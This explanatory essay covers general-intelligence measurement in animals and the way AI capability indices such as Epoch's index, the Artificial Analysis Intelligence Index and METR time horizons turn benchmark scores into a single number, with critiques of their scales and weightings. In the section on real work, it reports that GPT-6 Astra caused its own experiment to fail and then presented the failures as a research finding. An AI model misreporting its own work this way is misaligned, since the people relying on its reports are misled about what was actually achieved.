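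If Macphail was right, these animals all rank equally. But his hypothesis is hard to refute. A fish that fails a test may be less hungry than the rat that passed, or may not see the signals well, and nobody knows how to make a fish and a rat equally hungry. Bitterman's remedy was to vary the hunger, the reward and the signals in each species and check whether the difference persisted. This can rule out particular explanations, but a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest another. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species and that animals do more than learn associations.

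Other researchers have looked for a general factor within a single species, where fairness is less of a problem. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) report evidence for one in cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report evidence for one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Mélisande Aellen and colleagues (2021) found no such evidence in a reef fish.

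According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, several animal studies have found a factor that explains 30% to 60% of the variation in performance. The lower figure could arise by chance, because when 20 animals take six unrelated tests, the first principal component typically explains about a third of the variance. Many of the studies are about that small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, cites three earlier studies in which 6 to 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined the published correlations and found that they were low on average. The evidence for g is therefore much weaker in animals than in people.

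A factor can also summarise differences between species. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues compared reports on dozens of primate species. Species that used tools more often also tended to innovate, deceive and learn from one another more often. This supports a rough order among primates, which have similar eyes and hands. The finding doesn't extend to crows or octopuses, and it doesn't show that the same factor explains differences between individual chimpanzees.

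### People and AI on one scale

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave the same test to people and to a simple learning algorithm called Q-learning. The test drew on the theory of universal intelligence. Both moved between connected cells in small simulated worlds, where one object left rewards behind and another left penalties. People saw the cells as symbols on a screen. On average, they did no better than the algorithm.

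A test meant for every kind of agent still ranks them only on the tasks it includes. If such a test can't separate a person from Q-learning, people may not be very general learners outside the kind of world they know, but the test has also left out almost everything that a person can do and the algorithm can't.

Today's AI models can take many of the same tests as people. In September 2026, researchers added human test-takers, from an average person up to committees of experts, to a version of Epoch AI's capability index. The expected score on every benchmark rises with the index, so a model that ranks above a person is expected to do better on all of them. Real results contradict this, because most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and score near chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse.

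In their one-number version, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. That makes a single order possible, but at the cost of tests on which people do best. They then built a version with four abilities, in which the expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. A strong ability can make up for a weak one.

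The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. In scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models ranked above every human group. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%. In long computer tasks, the best models were about level with a skilled generalist. In abstract visual puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. The results for the fourth ability, answering older kinds of question, were uninformative because nobody had tested the newest models on those benchmarks. The data end in August 2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

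Even these separate rankings are uncertain. Results exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that new models usually improve on their predecessors. They also required experts to be at least as good as average people at every ability, so the order of the human groups is partly assumed. The analysis also assumes measurement invariance between people and models.

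Even with these assumptions, ten runs split between two solutions that fit the scores equally well. The best models were above the average person at visual puzzles in six runs and below in the other four. More human scores could show which solution is right, but not how much weight visual puzzles should get relative to science.

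## How AI capability indices turn many scores into one

Most comparisons of AI models measure only which model is better and by how much, without comparing the models with people. Organisations that publish single scores calculate them in four main ways. They average results from several tests, count how often each model beats the others, fit a curve that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, or estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete.

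### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis averages nine tests in its Intelligence Index:

| Test | What it involves | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Marks and comparisons with other models |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | Objectives met, or nothing after breaking a safeguard |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Meeting every criterion |
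| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Tests and marks, or nothing after failing an essential check |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% | Passing the tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | Passing every test |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | The right answer |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Right answers (10%) and not inventing any (5%) |
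| HLE-Diamond | Expert reasoning and knowledge | 10% | The right answer |

The way a test's scores are scaled also affects the index. AA-Briefcase produces a rating with no fixed maximum, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,800 becomes 65%, and each 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of a rating gap between models, just as doubling the test's weight would.

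The list of tests also changes, so a score from one version can't be compared with a score from another. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Claude Fable 5.1 had led GPT-6 Astra by five points on an older version of the index, but Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models tied at 53 on the newer one. On the next major version, released in October, the leader was 26 points ahead of the best downloadable models and 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counts as an open model although its developer had not yet released it for download. On the previous version, the leader had been only 3 points ahead of the best open model. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October to track models over time.

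### Ratings from pairwise wins

Chess organisations rate players by their results against one another. The same method works for AI models if a judge repeatedly chooses the better of two answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has a strength, s, and

P(A beats B) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ is A's strength and s₂ is B's. If A is three times as strong as B, A wins 75% of the time. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. A lead of 100 points always means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%, with a draw counted as half a win.

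Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that strength in this sense has a true zero, at which a competitor always loses. Doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds of winning against any opponent. This makes strength a ratio scale for winning, but not necessarily for the ability behind it. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will often hire Bob. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's with the first employer and only slightly above it with the second. Similarly, a more perceptive judge would spread AI models' ratings further apart even if the models stayed the same.

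### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and more recent models would nearly all score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method that Epoch AI uses to join such benchmarks together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, is

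score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which is about -1 for a score of 27% and about 2 for a score of 88%. A model that moves from 27% to 88% has therefore gained 3 units of capability if the slope is 1, but only 1.5 if the slope is 2.

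The same formula makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 73% |

Y is 2 units above X on the easy benchmark, and Z is 2 units above Y on the hard one, so Z is 4 units above X. The formula predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy benchmark and X would score 5% on the hard one.

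Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The many models that took more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale, as model Y does in the example.

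The scores can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's index sets Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 24 index points, which puts o3 at about 147.

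An index score can also be converted back into expected benchmark results. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano with an index score of 138.8 and 8% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 mini with 142.0 and 19%. The same version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on an easier set of competition problems.

The method works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Among 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 between categories. The factor analyses described earlier also found a large general factor in such scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variance in results. Differences between predicted and actual scores can show where models specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses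 images.

The index has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the scores. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A model that excels in one field can get a low overall score.

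### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead reports how long a task a model can complete. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon is one hour and α is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is 15 minutes in this case.

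This is Epoch's formula with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The two scales also agree in practice. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between capability and horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

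### The argument that these scales give order but not size

In that relationship, each one-unit gain on the original scale of Epoch's index multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so steady progress on the index looks exponential when measured in hours. Lewis argues that the two graphs show the same progress on differently stretched axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. The higher-scoring model is probably better, but its lead in points doesn't show by how much.

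Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis prefers the logarithmic scale because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a mathematics student an hour, but few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics.

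The logarithmic scale isn't a direct measurement either, because the logistic curve in Epoch's formula determines which gains count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the score from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% or from 98% to 99.3% counts as a gain of one unit of capability. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, those gains would be in the ratio 23 to 15 to 1.3. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

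Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it mostly changes the details of the graph. A more serious problem is that researchers design benchmarks to separate current models. Since 2024, they have released many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, on average.

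This could explain why progress on Epoch's scale seemed to speed up in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April of that year. METR's horizons also began to grow faster, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's test combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and longer tasks can exaggerate small improvements. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%.

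Lewis admits that the same data are also consistent with a real acceleration. The estimated date of the acceleration falls several months before the first reasoning models, but such dates are too rough to settle the matter. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Replies to the argument

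One reader replied to Lewis that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees. Another objected that steady progress on Epoch's index and exponential progress in time horizons are the same thing. This is correct, and Lewis had said so, but it doesn't show on which scale equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

Epoch AI calls its scale linear but adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When the index was launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues also argue that many uses of the scale don't require interpreting its units. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the plausible range is very wide. In principle, measuring this fall requires only the order of the models, because it compares the computing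 power used to train equally capable ones. But their method also uses the size of the gaps between scores, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

A scale can be useful for forecasting even if its units are partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been only slightly too low a year later. That accuracy is a good reason to forecast in index points and then convert them into expected benchmark scores. It doesn't show that every ten-point gain is equally impressive, which Epoch AI says should be true in theory. On the original scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although the earlier advance impressed many users more. Ho and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of data on older models may explain the mismatch.

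Lewis thinks economic figures such as revenue are the least bad summary, because a dollar has a clear meaning. But extending their trends is no safer. One reader noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, the company would be as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### When strengths can't offset weaknesses

Epoch's index, like an average, lets a model's strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for someone who will use the model only where it is strong, but less so for a job that needs every ability at once, such as a research project that fails if either the experiment or the analysis is wrong.

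Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores on the Intelligence Index. The table compares them with those of an imaginary model that scores 25 in every category.

| | Mistral Large 4 | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 | 25 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 25 |
| Science | 13.0 | 25 |
| General | 31.7 | 25 |
| **Average** | **26.1** | **25** |
| **Geometric mean** | **23.7** | **25** |
| **Weakest category** | **13.0** | **25** |

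Mistral's model ranks first by average and second by both geometric mean and weakest-link scoring. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so doubling any one score raises the result by 19%. With an average, doubling the model's knowledge-work score would add about 10 points, while doubling its science score would add only about 3. Weakest-link scoring uses only the lowest score.

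Both alternatives depend on comparable scores even more than the average does. Mistral's low science score may partly reflect hard tests. Artificial Analysis scores only 40 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2, having removed the 30 that seven leading models always solved. With those questions included, Mistral's science score might not look so low. A geometric mean also falls to zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scored 57% on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues but scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean would be zero.

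A reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a less severe method that penalises uneven profiles reduces GPT-5's score to about 24%. The reader adds that GPT-5 could automate only 1.7% of 240 freelance projects. The lower score looks closer to that result, but one comparison can't show that the method is generally better at predicting performance on paid work.

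The Intelligence Index already uses weakest-link scoring within some of its tests. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and a model must meet all of them to pass. If a model met each criterion independently 90% of the time, it would pass 26% of the tasks. At 95%, it would pass 52%. That improvement would raise the score by 26 points, compared with 5 points if the test gave partial credit.

### How well an index predicts real work

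In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results by hand against the requirements they would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were two points apart on Epoch's index, both met 65% of the requirements on average.

That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement.

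None of the six models that Hong tested in November met Epoch's standard either, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a model can do the work unaided.

Results also depend on which kinds of work a test includes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering. Epoch's test covers the work of one small organisation, and its markers must use their own judgement. But the benchmarks in an index mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, so the index may miss differences in how models handle open-ended work.

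Tests of real work can also change as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score low even as models take over more of the work.

### Uses for a single number

A single number is most useful when the differences between models are large. GPT-4 is about 40 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, and no reasonable choice of benchmarks would reverse their order. The index can show that models have improved over several years, even though no single benchmark stayed useful that long. It can also be used to roughly estimate how a model would score on a benchmark it hasn't taken.

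A buyer can use an index to make a shortlist, then test the models on the intended work and compare prices. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task. The effort settings also have to be comparable, since Opus scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

A single score is easier to defend when its weights come from a particular purpose. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, and weights each ability by how often that field's work requires it. Its finance index gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. Epoch AI also has separate indexes for a few domains. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, six points more than in software engineering, a difference that its overall score does not show.

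Governments could use an index as an early warning that AI progress is speeding up. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. Because it also raised many false alarms, they recommend using it alongside other evidence to decide when to investigate further.
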